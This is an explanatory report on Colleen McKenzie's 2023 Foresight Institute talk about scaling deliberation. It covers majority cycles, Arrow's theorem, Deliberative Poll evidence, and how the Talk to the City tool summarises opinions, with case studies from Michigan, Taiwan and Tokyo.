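# Colleen McKenzie's talks at Foresight Institute events on AI and cooperation

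## What McKenzie presented at Foresight, and what the record shows

In July 2023, Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research lab, gave a short talk called "Scaling Deliberation" at a Foresight Institute workshop in San Francisco. McKenzie argued that a group making a decision needs to discuss its members' reasons as well as count their preferences, and that software can help very large groups do this.

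Deliberation here means discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before the group decides. The software was Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute's open-source tool, which uses language models to sort many people's comments into themes and claims. "Scaling Deliberation" is the only McKenzie talk found in Foresight's published material. McKenzie attended at least two later Foresight events without presenting, and was listed as a speaker at another event that Foresight helped to run.

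### The two institutes

The Foresight Institute dates from the mid-1980s (its own reports give both 1986 and 1987) and supports science and technology that it considers too early-stage or too interdisciplinary for established funders. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023), the report on the event where McKenzie spoke, lists as examples longevity biotechnology, molecular machines, brain-computer interfaces, space exploration and "multipolar" AI, meaning futures with many powerful AI systems, none of them dominant. Foresight awards prizes and grants, supports fellows and runs a series of two-day workshops.

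Intelligent Cooperation is Foresight's programme on using computing, cryptography and AI to help people, and later AIs, cooperate. The ideas come largely from *Gaming the Future*, a book co-written by Foresight's president, Allison Duettmann. *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* (Duettmann and King, 2022) summarises the case Mark S. Miller made at an earlier Foresight workshop on the theme in October 2022. Miller, chief scientist of the smart-contract company Agoric, argued that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because people working through institutions solve problems that none of them could solve alone. He also argued that the infrastructure this cooperation relies on has very bad security, and that AI is making the holes easier to exploit.

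So most of the programme is about protecting records, identities, transactions and AI models. McKenzie's subject is an earlier step. A group has to reach an agreement before it can secure one, and that requires somebody to find out what the members want and why.

The late Peter Eckersley, a pioneer of internet security, founded the AI Objectives Institute. It works with academics, economists, entrepreneurs and government advisers to keep human aims central to AI and to future economic systems, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Objectives Institute*. The Foresight Institute's biography of McKenzie describes a product manager with eight years' experience at startups and large companies who had developed software, designed user interfaces and run corporate operations, but it gives no title at the AI Objectives Institute. McKenzie has also been that institute's executive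 director, though Foresight's event listings give only the affiliation, so they don't show when McKenzie held the post.

### The July 2023 workshop

The event took place on 10 and 11 July 2023 at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. Foresight invited sixty researchers, engineers and funders from cryptography, security and AI. Duettmann and colleagues asked them how these technologies can secure cooperation between people, and how to extend that to cooperation between people and emerging AIs.

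Foresight Institute's agenda, *Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2023* (2023), lists three blocks of "lightning presentations" that fill most of the first day. McKenzie was second on the list for the opening block, after Jan Leike of OpenAI. The block's five speakers shared ninety minutes, so an equal split would have given each at most eighteen minutes. After the three blocks, participants formed working groups, which met the next morning and presented their projects after lunch. Attendees voted for the projects they thought most promising.

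The other talks were fairly technical. Duettmann and colleagues summarise twenty-one introductory sessions, including Leike on aligning superintelligent systems, Matjaz Leonardis on hidden back doors in machine-learning models and Mark Davis on chips that support cryptography. A talk about how the public might argue better fit the first of the workshop's two questions, but it didn't use cryptography, which the event's title mentions.

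Foresight Institute first announced McKenzie's colleague Deger Turan as the speaker for "Talk to the City: AI for Hearing the Many", in *Security, Cryptograhy AI Workshop in SF* (2023), an advance notice on the forum LessWrong. The agenda gives the same title but lists McKenzie as the speaker. The workshop report and the recording use the title "Scaling Deliberation", which shifts the emphasis from the tool to the activity it is meant to serve. Foresight gave no reason for either change.

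Other parts of the line-up also changed, evidently until late. The notice also announced Robin Hanson, the George Mason University economist, and the researcher known as Davidad, but neither is among the speakers in the final report. The talk by Evan Miyazono of Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised computing, changed from "Practical Preference Aggregation" to "Controllable AI with Open Agency Systems".

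### What survives of the talk

Foresight has published a video of the talk and a seven-sentence summary. The same summary appears in the workshop report, on an event page and on the recording's own page, Foresight Institute's *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, with only a capital letter in McKenzie's name differing. The three copies therefore do not corroborate each other. Foresight provides no transcript with the video, so the written version of the argument is Foresight's paraphrase, and a phrase such as "social choice dilemmas" may or may not be McKenzie's.

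By that account, McKenzie began by saying that people have needs and wants that their preferences about outcomes do not capture. Voting on preferences has further problems, because opinions change and a reasonable voting rule can still give an inconsistent or arbitrary result. Discussion helps because people explain their reasoning and uncover the values behind it, but it gets harder as the group grows. At this point, McKenzie introduced Talk to the City, which combines chatbots with clustering (using a computer to group texts with similar meanings).

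McKenzie also set out plans to identify which views are compatible and which conflict, track how preferences change over time, and help groups organise and reflect at scale. The talk ended with a call for collaborators and ideas. These were plans as of July 2023, and they cover a good part of deliberation. A tool that sorts comments can show a group what its members think, but tracking preferences over time would show whether anyone then reconsiders.

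Foresight's summary includes no example of a vote that went wrong, no community that had used the tool and no measure of results. McKenzie may well have supplied all of these in the talk, since the summary is only about 120 words long, so an objection to the written argument may not apply to the talk. Foresight's reports also contain small errors. One page spells the name of a workshop speaker, Dmitrii Usynin, in two different ways, and the report on another Foresight event that year calls McKenzie's employer "the Objective Institute". These errors are minor, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the reports' exact wording.

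### Other appearances

Foresight's event pages usually list presenters separately from participants. The page for the July workshop, Foresight Institute's *2023 Intelligent Cooperation* (2023), lists McKenzie among the presenters. The pages for two 2024 events list McKenzie among the participants.

One was a hackathon in San Francisco where teams designed institutions for a world with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Turan also took part. The recordings on the event's page, Foresight Institute's *2024 Xhope TAI Institution Design Hackathon* (2024), include a group presentation titled "Global Deliberation Coordinator". Foresight does not name the group's members there, and the title's closeness to McKenzie's subject is not enough to credit McKenzie with the presentation.

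The other was the next workshop in the cryptography and security series, on 14 and 15 May 2024. The AI Objectives Institute did have a presenter there, but Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) names Portia Fox in that role and again lists McKenzie as a participant.

LabWeek Field Building, which ran from 10 to 16 June 2024, is harder to classify. It took place inside Edge Esmeralda, a temporary town in Healdsburg, California. Protocol Labs' *Announcing LabWeek Field Building Edge Esmeralda in June 2024* (2024) presents it as Protocol Labs' own conference, held "in collaboration with" Foresight. Protocol Labs' invitation, *Join us for LabWeek*, describes Protocol Labs as instigator and Foresight as curator. Edge City's *Detailed event view* told the town's residents that both organisations would lead that week's programme. The event is most fairly described as a Protocol Labs event whose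 content Foresight helped to choose.

The page for LabWeek's *Human-AI Cooperation* track listed McKenzie as one of nine confirmed speakers. The organisers noted there that they were still in the early stages of sending invitations. No title, time slot or recording of a McKenzie talk at LabWeek has been found, so the record shows only that she was announced as a speaker.

That leaves Vision Weekend, Foresight's annual gathering across all its fields, held in more than one country. No Vision Weekend talk by McKenzie has turned up in the material for 2022 to 2025, but the evidence is better for some years than for others:

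- **2022.** The Foresight Institute's programme gives session titles without speakers. It can neither confirm a McKenzie talk nor exclude one.
- **2023.** McKenzie is missing from the presenter lists for both France and the United States in Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023). Foresight issued those lists before the events, however, and could have added people later. The American edition had a panel on Intelligent Cooperation, the obvious place for McKenzie to appear, and the page for it, Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2023* (2023), names no panellists.
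- **2024.** The long list of presenters in Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2024* (2024) does not include McKenzie.
- **2025.** McKenzie is not among the presenters in Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025* (2025). Turan is there under the AI Objectives Institute's name, but for office hours, where attendees drop in to talk.

Even the two later lists have a gap, because Vision Weekend lets attendees propose their own sessions, and in 2025 anyone could offer a lightning talk. McKenzie could have made an unlisted contribution, but a scheduled talk in 2024 or 2025 looks unlikely.

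### Institutional alignment, and a colleague's question about economies

In AI research, alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. The AI Objectives Institute aims to solve the same problem for organisations, markets and governments, an aim called institutional alignment. On its home page, the institute says it focuses on making large-scale systems, "including AI, markets, and bureaucracies", serve humanity's interests by decoding and realigning incentives.

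It rests on an analogy between AI systems and human organisations. Engineers train an AI system towards a target they can measure, and things go wrong when meeting that target doesn't achieve what they wanted. A company that maximises profit, or an agency that works to a quota, can fail in much the same way. One of the institute's projects, Markets as Learning Optimizers, directly compares optimisation in AI with optimisation in social systems.

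The institute names broad public input and scalable cooperation among its methods. Talk to the City would fit there, since steering an institution towards what people want requires first learning what they want. This link between the tool and institutional alignment comes from the institute's mission, as Foresight's summary of McKenzie's talk contains nothing about markets, bureaucracies or institutional alignment.

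Two of McKenzie's colleagues had come closer to the subject at Foresight's Existential Hope Day, a San Francisco event about positive futures, on 27 February 2023. Turan spoke there with Gaia Dempsey of the forecasting platform Metaculus. According to *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023), the two discussed an experiment in which AI systems gather varied viewpoints to improve coordination. The report does not name the experiment, but it resembles Talk to the City.

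The argument about economies came from Tushant Jha (TJ), then a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and head of strategic research at the AI Objectives Institute. TJ asked what economic systems maximise in the long run. The textbook answer would be the satisfaction of consumers' preferences, but TJ noted that those preferences may be inconsistent and that a clear direction for a whole economy is hard to define. For example, if someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, producers can't identify which drink would satisfy that person most.

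TJ then compared three ideas of a good outcome. The first was well-being, or how well people's lives go. The second was preference satisfaction, or whether people get what they want. The third was the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its members are able to do and be. These can diverge because a person may get exactly what they asked for and be worse off, or be content with very few real options. TJ also compared pre-industrial economies with modern ones and argued that material abundance is not the only thing that drives an economy, especially as more of life becomes digital. On this view, the choice of definition matters even more for economies after transformative AI.

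Duettmann and Erkers attribute all of this to TJ, and Foresight's account of McKenzie's talk does not include it. Both speakers, however, were reluctant to take people's stated preferences at face value.

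## Why McKenzie argued for deliberation as well as voting

McKenzie criticized voting because it misses people's needs, opinions change, and combining preferences can go wrong (a social choice problem). These criticisms assume that a group's decision should reflect what its members need and why, a premise that is not in the Foresight Institute's summary of the talk. Without that premise, people's needs beyond their preferred outcomes would not count against voting. This report also adds the worked example, the theorem and the studies below to McKenzie's argument.

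According to the summary, McKenzie argued that discussion repairs some faults of voting. Some political theorists go further. Landemore, in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, describes deliberative democracy as the view that laws are legitimate only if they result from public, inclusive discussion among equals. On this view, people have a right to understand the reasons behind the rules that apply to them.

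### A majority cycle

Suppose 100 residents must decide what to do about traffic on their high street. (The example is invented and does not come from the talk.) Option A leaves the street open to cars, B closes it to cars at weekends and C closes it all week. The residents rank the options from best to worst:

| Residents | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
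| 35 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 25 | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The 25 want the cars gone, but if they can't have a full closure, they would rather leave the street as it is than close it on weekends. They rely on a bus that uses the street, and they expect a weekend closure to reroute it every Saturday.

Before the discussion, A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever option the residents choose, a majority would have preferred another. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox. It arises only when the residents' rankings are combined, since each resident's own ranking is consistent.

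It also gives the chair of the meeting a lot of power. If the chair puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If the chair starts with B against C, A wins, and if with C against A, B wins.

Now suppose the residents talk before voting. The 25 explain their worry about the bus, and the bus company offers to keep running along the street during a weekend closure. The 25 still want a full closure most, but they now prefer a weekend closure to none. B then beats A by 60 to 40 and still beats C by 75 to 25, so there is no longer a cycle. Nobody has changed their first choice, but the 25 reordered their other two options after the discussion brought out a need that the ballot couldn't record.

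The example works because the 25 changed their rankings in a way that removed the cycle. If the residents had started with the rankings in the right-hand column, and a discussion had persuaded the 25 that a weekend closure would ruin their bus service, the discussion would have created the cycle.

### Single-peaked preferences and Arrow's theorem

After the discussion, the residents' preferences are single-peaked. When the options are ordered by how much they restrict cars (A, B, C), each resident has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

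Before the discussion, the 25 broke the pattern by ranking both ends of the line above the middle. Reordering the three options would not have helped, because the pattern requires that nobody ranks the middle option last, and each option was somebody's last choice.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting cannot cycle when preferences are single-peaked. Ties aside, the winner is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when everyone lines up by first choice. In the high street example, the median voter is one of the 35 who favour B, which can be seen as a compromise.

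Cycles are one case of a wider problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet five reasonable conditions whenever there are more than two options. The philosopher Christian List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, sets them out:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent group ranking, without cycles.
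- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always decides.

A better voting system therefore can't fully solve the problem as long as people submit only rankings. But Arrow's theorem doesn't mean that every vote goes wrong. The political scientist William Riker thought such results undermined the idea of a "will of the people", but according to List, that reading has become less widely accepted. Theorists have looked for ways to avoid the problem, such as letting voters rate options instead of only ranking them.

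Single-peaked preferences offer another way around Arrow's theorem, because majority rule meets his other four conditions if everyone's preferences have this pattern. In *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992), Miller argued that discussion tends to produce it. John Dryzek and List developed the idea in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), arguing that deliberation can promote the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. They concluded that social choice theory shows that democracy needs deliberation, not that democracy is impossible.

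The proposed mechanism can work even when people disagree about what to do. For example, members of a group choosing a source of electricity might first realise that they are trading cost against the environment. They then learn how the options compare: coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. (The prices come from a 2013 example.) Finally, each member picks a favourite and ranks the others by how close they are to it. The members may still disagree about coal and wind, but they agree on what the choice is about, which List calls a meta-consensus.

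### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) were the first to test this idea empirically, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used nine Deliberative Polls. James Fishkin, a co-author, developed this method, in which organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators, question panels of experts and policymakers, and then answer the interview questions again.

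The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, an airport in New Haven, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, the researchers looked for the left-to-right order of the options that made the most participants' rankings single-peaked, and calculated the share of participants with such rankings. In the invented high street example, that share would rise from 0.75 to 1.

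In the real polls it rose by an average of 0.101, or about ten percentage points. The gain was 0.141 for the seven issues that had received little public attention and 0.116 for three with a moderate amount. The three most prominent issues had no gain (-0.006). The biggest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, an obscure question whose options have a natural order from no sharing to compulsory sharing.

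The best evidence that the weekend's discussions caused this comes from New Haven. Half the participants there discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first, and on tax sharing the rise came largely or entirely around the time each half discussed it. Agreement on the best option fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so participants were not simply converging on one answer. The rise was also larger among participants who ended the weekend better informed (0.147, against 0.052 for the rest), which suggests they were not just copying politicians they liked.

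The polls also support McKenzie's point about changing opinions. Before the Australian weekend, 170 participants put a directly elected president first and 69 put a president chosen by parliament first. Afterwards, the figures were 67 and 209. Votes on the Friday and the Sunday would have produced different winners, and the same was true of eight of the thirteen issues.

On all thirteen issues, one option could already beat or tie with every rival before anyone deliberated, so the polls don't show deliberation removing a cycle. List and colleagues found that preferences moved towards a pattern that makes cycles less likely, which is weaker evidence than seeing actual cycles disappear. They measured rankings and factual knowledge, so their study mostly doesn't test the claim that discussion uncovers people's values. They came closest in three of the Texas polls, where people ranked broad goals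 such as low cost and environmental quality, and those rankings became more single-peaked.

Cycles also seem to be rare in practice, even without organised deliberation. List gives a mathematical reason: if voters are even slightly more likely to hold some rankings than others, in a suitable pattern, the chance of a cycle shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Cycles are therefore a poor reason to build deliberation tools for very large groups. McKenzie's other complaint, that votes leave out what people need and why, is a better reason.

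Some theoretical work supports that complaint. A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone feels, so a voting rule may pick an option that is much worse for the group overall than the best one. Theorists call the worst-case ratio between the two the rule's distortion. *Deliberation via Matching* (2025) describes a model in which voters deliberate in threes, and the group then chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. This brings the distortion below 3, which no rule can do from rankings alone unless it uses chance. The result applies to idealised voters, but it holds with or without a cycle.

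### Objections to deliberation

Discussion can make people more extreme, an effect the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed as group polarisation in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*. After talking among themselves, a mildly conservative group can become strongly conservative, and a mildly progressive group can become strongly progressive.

List replies that researchers have seen this mostly in groups whose members think alike, while Deliberative Polls are designed to mix people. In twenty-one such polls, small groups moved towards the nearer extreme slightly less than half the time. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, goes further and argues that deliberation can reduce polarisation. These points are reassuring about random samples with moderators and balanced briefings, but much less so about a group that people choose to join, since they may well join because they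 already agree.

A group can also be polarised without its votes forming cycles. Members split between the two ends of a line can still have single-peaked preferences, and the group's votes will then be consistent even if its members strongly dislike each other.

In 1997 the political scientist Lynn Sanders made a different complaint, that deliberation gives people unequal influence. Those who are less articulate or assertive, or who are listened to less, are often already disadvantaged. Voting at least counts them equally. But if discussion first moves everyone towards the views of the confident and well educated, the vote will look fairer than it is.

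The same twenty-one polls partly address this concern. Groups moved towards the starting views of men, better-educated members or richer members slightly less than half the time, so there was no general drift in their favour. But moderators in these polls try to stop anyone from dominating, and the figures show where opinions ended up, not who got to speak. The polls are good evidence that careful organisation can prevent this kind of influence, but they provide little evidence about ordinary meetings.

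McKenzie's argument also depends on people changing their minds because of good arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that opinion change after deliberation is related to people taking up well-reasoned arguments, in ways that standard measures of polarisation may miss. But in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found in computer simulations that when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create irrational group preferences instead of removing them. This might help explain why the polls showed no gain on the most prominent issues, where people's views were presumably more fixed, although the simulations did not test those cases.

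The economist Jonathan Aldred has objected that many issues don't fit on a single line. A new airport involves noise, jobs and climate, and two people may care about different things. This is a problem for the explanation based on meta-consensus, but less so for the conclusion, because looser patterns in people's rankings also prevent cycles. For example, cycles can't occur if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks top, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last.

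### Why a group still needs a decision rule

Discussion can make a cycle less likely, but it rarely produces unanimity, so people still have to vote. Landemore notes that even in Jürgen Habermas's model of deliberation, one of the most demanding, people aim for agreement but must finish with a majority decision.

The choice of voting rule can undo the benefits of discussion. In the high street example, B beats both rivals head to head after the residents have talked. But if the council asks everyone only for their first choice, A wins with 40 votes, even though the other 60 residents rank it last. A run-off between the two leading options would elect B.

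There is no perfect rule for a group that talks and then votes, either. In *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023) propose a modest requirement. When people win others over to their view, the vote should not leave all of the persuaders worse off than if nobody had deliberated. Otherwise people might do better to keep quiet. They prove that no rule can guarantee this while also respecting unanimous preferences and preventing any one person from having too much power.

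Like Arrow's result, this one shows what can go wrong, but not how often. A group can avoid the problem by giving something up. For example, it could honour unanimity only when everyone has the same first choice, but it might then sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Miller thought that a deliberating group might be able to vary its decision rule with the type of issue, so the group could also discuss which rule to use.

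## How Talk to the City works and whether it scales deliberation

Talk to the City makes it much easier to find out what a large group thinks and why. It doesn't get members to respond to each other, which is the part of deliberation most likely to change minds. The AI Objectives Institute has been fairly open about this limitation.

### Why large groups struggle to discuss anything

Only one person can usefully speak at a time, so a two-hour meeting gives ten people twelve minutes each, a hundred people 72 seconds each, and ten thousand people less than a second each. Organisers can give each person more time to speak by splitting a crowd into small groups, as Deliberative Polls do, but listening time is still limited. If ten thousand people split into groups of ten, each person hears nine others and misses 9,990. Listening to everyone for one minute each would take 167 hours, or about four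 working weeks.

*Augmented Deliberation*, a chapter of Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang's book *Plurality*, uses the term "broad listening" for taking in what many different people think. This is still slow and expensive, even though one person can now reach millions cheaply. Talk to the City is meant to make it faster and cheaper. Someone reads a report in an hour instead of listening for four weeks, so their understanding depends heavily on what the software leaves out.

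### The version McKenzie presented

Clustering, one of the two techniques McKenzie described in 2023, sorted the texts. The early tool used BERTopic for this, according to *Talk to the City*, a page of third-party notes by nishio. BERTopic turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One component, UMAP, shortens the lists until each text is a point on a simple map. Another, HDBSCAN, groups points that are close together, and each group is a possible theme. HDBSCAN can leave isolated points out of every group, which helps filter out noise but may also exclude an unusual but important opinion.

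Each chatbot represented a group's perspective, and a user could question it instead of reading a list of statements typical of the group. Tang worked with the institute on the tool in Taiwan. In a transcript on SayIt, an archive of public conversations, Tang said that after consultations in Taipei and Tainan, visitors to the website could "have a conversation with those people's avatar, so to speak".

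The tool's chatbot seems to have become less prominent. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (May 2024), a technical description of the tool, lists a report and a data file as outputs, but no chatbot. A month later, in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, Turan and McKenzie (2024) described a different use for chatbots, interviewing participants, and wrote that those features were still in development. In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Turan called the chat interface "just what we know so far" and expected better interfaces.

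### From comments to a report

The 2024 version relies on a language model for most of the work, in five steps:

1. **Collect comments.** An organiser asks the group an open question and uploads the answers as a spreadsheet. Each row has an identifier, a participant and a comment. Software transcribes any audio or video first.
2. **Draft topics.** The model reads all the text and proposes a two-level list of topics and subtopics.
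3. **Extract claims.** The model turns each comment into short claims and files each one under a subtopic, with the passage it came from.
4. **Merge duplicates.** The model compares the claims within each subtopic and combines those that mean the same thing, keeping all the source passages.
5. **Build the report.** The software sorts topics by the number of claims and makes an interactive web page, where a reader can go from a topic to a claim to somebody's actual words.

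Here is how three invented comments about the high street from the last section might go through these steps:

| Comment | Extracted claims | Topic and subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| "Close it to cars, but my mum needs the Saturday bus." | The street should close to cars. The Saturday bus should keep running. | Closure: how much. Transport: buses. |
| "If they move the bus at weekends, I can't get to work." | The weekend bus should stay on its route. | Transport: buses. |
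| "My deliveries come before nine. After that I don't mind." | Early deliveries should continue. | Business: deliveries. |

The model would probably merge the two bus claims into one with two sources. The council would then learn about the bus, but readers would have to open the quotations to notice that the first resident wants a closure and the second may not.

The AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, an early product page, describes a tool that extracted arguments first and then grouped them. The tool now drafts the topics first, which should give clearer headings but leaves no obvious place for a comment that fits none of them.

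Organisers can edit the instructions to the model, including the number of groups, the suggested themes and how readily it merges claims. This flexibility also gives them a milder version of a chair's power over the order of votes. In 2024 the AI Objectives Institute said that processing about a hundred paragraph-long answers usually cost under $10.

Talk to the City has several versions. One of them, Turbo, breaks interviews, surveys and forum posts into "atomic" claims, according to the *tttc-turbo documentation*. By September 2025 the AI Objectives Institute was offering a hosted version, which it says sorts similar claims into a nested tree of topics.

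It is unclear whether anyone maintains the tool in 2026. In a late 2024 snapshot of the AI Objectives Institute's code repositories, the original report software had last changed in August 2024. The institute was still active in February 2026, when it issued a newsletter listed on Reletter under *AOI's Newsletter*, but that doesn't show that anyone still maintains the code.

### Michigan, Taiwan and Tokyo

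The best-documented use of Talk to the City is also one of the smallest. In summer 2023, the institute worked with Silent Cry, a non-profit serving formerly incarcerated people and their families, on a report called Heal Michigan. It drew on about eight hours of video interviews in which twelve people, ten of whom had been in prison, described their communities' problems and suggested solutions. The aim was to show lawmakers and possible allies a report with video clips supporting its claims.

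The participants then checked every claim and flagged 26 of the 529 (4.9 per cent). They asked for fifteen to be removed, as duplicates or for other reasons, and marked seven as inaccurate and four as filed under the wrong topic. Half the participants flagged nothing, while one flagged five of 37 claims. This is a good result for accuracy, but the group was very small.

The Taiwanese case was larger, with more than 400 people taking part in five workshops on AI in 2023 and producing over 2,000 opinions. Organisers interviewed experts, sent out reading material and ran discussions, some in small groups. They used Talk to the City only afterwards, along with Polis (a platform where people vote on each other's short statements) and manual review, to summarise what people had said. The report showed concerns about society and culture that cut across the workshops' official topics. Several people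 familiar with other online tools told the institute and the ministry that it conveyed the context of the issues better than those tools had.

Turan and McKenzie report no decision that followed from either project, which is a gap in the evidence for a tool meant to help groups make decisions.

In the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, Takahiro Anno, a little-known candidate, collected voters' comments through social media, online forms and phone calls, and used Talk to the City to display the range of views. Voters could also propose changes to his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers discuss and edit shared files. They submitted 104 changes in fifteen days, and the campaign adopted 85. Because these changes went through GitHub, where people could discuss a specific text, they aren't evidence that Talk to the City's summaries changed policy. Anno came fifth with more than 150,000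 votes. He later used the tool for a consultation on Tokyo's plan for 2050, which had gathered over 10,000 opinions by mid-December 2024.

### Lost and distorted opinions

The Michigan error rate is a poor measure of what is missing from the report, because it comes from participants checking the claims that were in it. One interviewee had left prison, failed to find housing and moved into an abandoned house because it felt safer than the streets. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. Every version of the report left this story out of the quotations on access to housing. "There needs to be better access to housing" summarizes such stories accurately but omits nearly everything in them that might move a legislator.

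A similar problem affects rare opinions. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might group those under "community impact" or drop them. The same concern applies to Talk to the City because its standard report puts the most common topics first.

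The developers respond by keeping the detail available. In Taiwan they accepted a long and rather unwieldy list of subtopics to avoid blurring distinct ideas, and readers can always open the quotations behind a claim. This helps with opinions the model has extracted, but not with those it has missed. Weinberg proposes a better check, which is to test independently whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and to rule it out for public use if it fails. The Michigan review didn't include such a test.

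Turan and McKenzie found no made-up claims in the Michigan report, but they found that the model had merged similar ideas both there and in Taiwan. One Taiwanese participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients. Another asked whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying patients to hospital. The model combined these into a claim that caregivers might visit hospital less often. The first question is about convenience and the second could be about loneliness, so a policymaker might well want to treat them differently.

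In May 2024, the institute estimated that up to 10 per cent of extracted opinions were redundant or in the wrong place. It asks readers to treat reports as "accurate but not precise". Turan and McKenzie also worried that training language models to be less offensive could lead them to misreport offensive opinions, which a faithful summary has to include.

Their main remedies are links to the source and confirmation by participants. Confirmation could work for large groups because each person only has to check their own claims (about 44 in Michigan). But organisers would have to contact everyone again, and people who gave a quick answer to an online survey may not bother to check their claims.

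### What became of the three plans

McKenzie's first plan was to identify compatible and conflicting views, and the institute did build something to identify the conflicting ones. By May 2024 it was describing a tool that analysed disagreements between groups of respondents and suggested which points those disagreements depended on. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes an extension to the tool, in which the model reads the speakers' claims on a topic and writes a "crux", a statement chosen to divide them as sharply as possible. Users can sort the cruxes by how controversial they are and compare the speakers' positions on each. The baseline example was a toy dataset of manifestos about AI.

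This is a useful addition, since a list of popular opinions doesn't show a group what it has to settle. But the model infers the cruxes from what people have already said, so the speakers might reject the wording or turn out to agree once somebody asks them directly. Tang said in another SayIt transcript that the tool could also find potential "bridging statements", which people on different sides might accept.

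The second plan, tracking how preferences change, doesn't appear in the process card or the hosted version's documentation. The documented spreadsheet has no column for comment dates. An organiser could run the same survey twice and compare the reports, but the model might draft different topics the second time, which would make it hard to tell whether opinions had changed or the comments had just been grouped differently.

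The third plan, helping groups organise and reflect, reached the prototype stage. By late 2024 the institute's public code included a WhatsApp bot for collecting people's views and an "elicitation bot". The institute made a more ambitious attempt with the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project. Under the proposed process, a random committee of experts would review each proposal, and members would then vote and give their reasons, which Talk to the City would display. If the vote was mixed, the proposal would go back to the committee for revision and a second vote, so members' reasons could affect the next version.

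In the trial, fewer than half the members responded, and many of those voted without giving a reason, so the reports were thin. Turan and McKenzie suggest that a more conversational bot might get people to say more. It might, but the members also had little incentive to write much, whereas people in Michigan talked for hours because the subject was their own lives.

### Summary or deliberation?

Talk to the City improves on a ballot by collecting people's reasons, and it can show those reasons to other people. Whether anybody then responds or reconsiders depends on the organiser. The institute lists this as a deliberate limitation, saying the process "lacks the feedback loops of participant dialogue" that help people find common ground. It adds that automated analysis "can't replace human discussions".

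DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, has tried to pin down what scaling deliberation would mean. McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, separate five things:

- scaling out, or involving more people in one process
- scaling up to higher levels of government
- scaling across, or running more processes
- scaling deep, or having more influence on decisions
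- scaling in, or improving the discussion itself

Talk to the City mostly helps by carrying the views of a wider public to a smaller group that deliberates. McKinney and Chwalisz worry that software for very large groups could weaken the trust and personal contact that make discussion work. They reserve the word "deliberation" for processes in which people mostly talk and listen in real time, and call using Polis alone "opinion-mapping".

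The real-time requirement seems too strict, because people can deliberate well by letter. But they do so by replying to each other, and a survey followed by a Talk to the City report gives them no chance to reply unless someone arranges another round. If a leader simply acts on the report, the process looks a lot like the preference aggregation that McKenzie criticised, except that people write more than they would on a ballot. *Plurality* similarly suggests that feeding comments into a machine and using its output could count as a sophisticated form of voting. This is also harder to audit than a vote that anyone can recount, because few people can explain how a model arrived at a summary.

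In the documented uses, no one measured whether reading a report changed anyone's mind. Researchers could test this with the before-and-after design of Deliberative Polls. They would survey a group, give the report to a random half, and then survey everyone again. Until someone does this, the evidence supports Talk to the City only as a way of summarising opinion.

Other software gets closer to discussion. The Habermas Machine, an early experiment from 2024, used a language model to draft a statement from participants' written opinions and then revise it in response to their criticisms. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators. They never spoke to each other, but they did respond to a text built from other people's views. On Stanford's online platform, people talk in small groups, and the software gives each of them equal speaking time. McKinney and Chwalisz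 cite 2025 research by Fishkin and colleagues suggesting that processes with very many participants can lead to more reflective voting.

De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, distinguish platforms that aggregate opinions from those that map how arguments relate. Their own tool, BCause, turns a meeting transcript into an argument map that people can continue to work on online. Talk to the City mostly aggregates opinions, although its crux feature moves it some way towards argument mapping.

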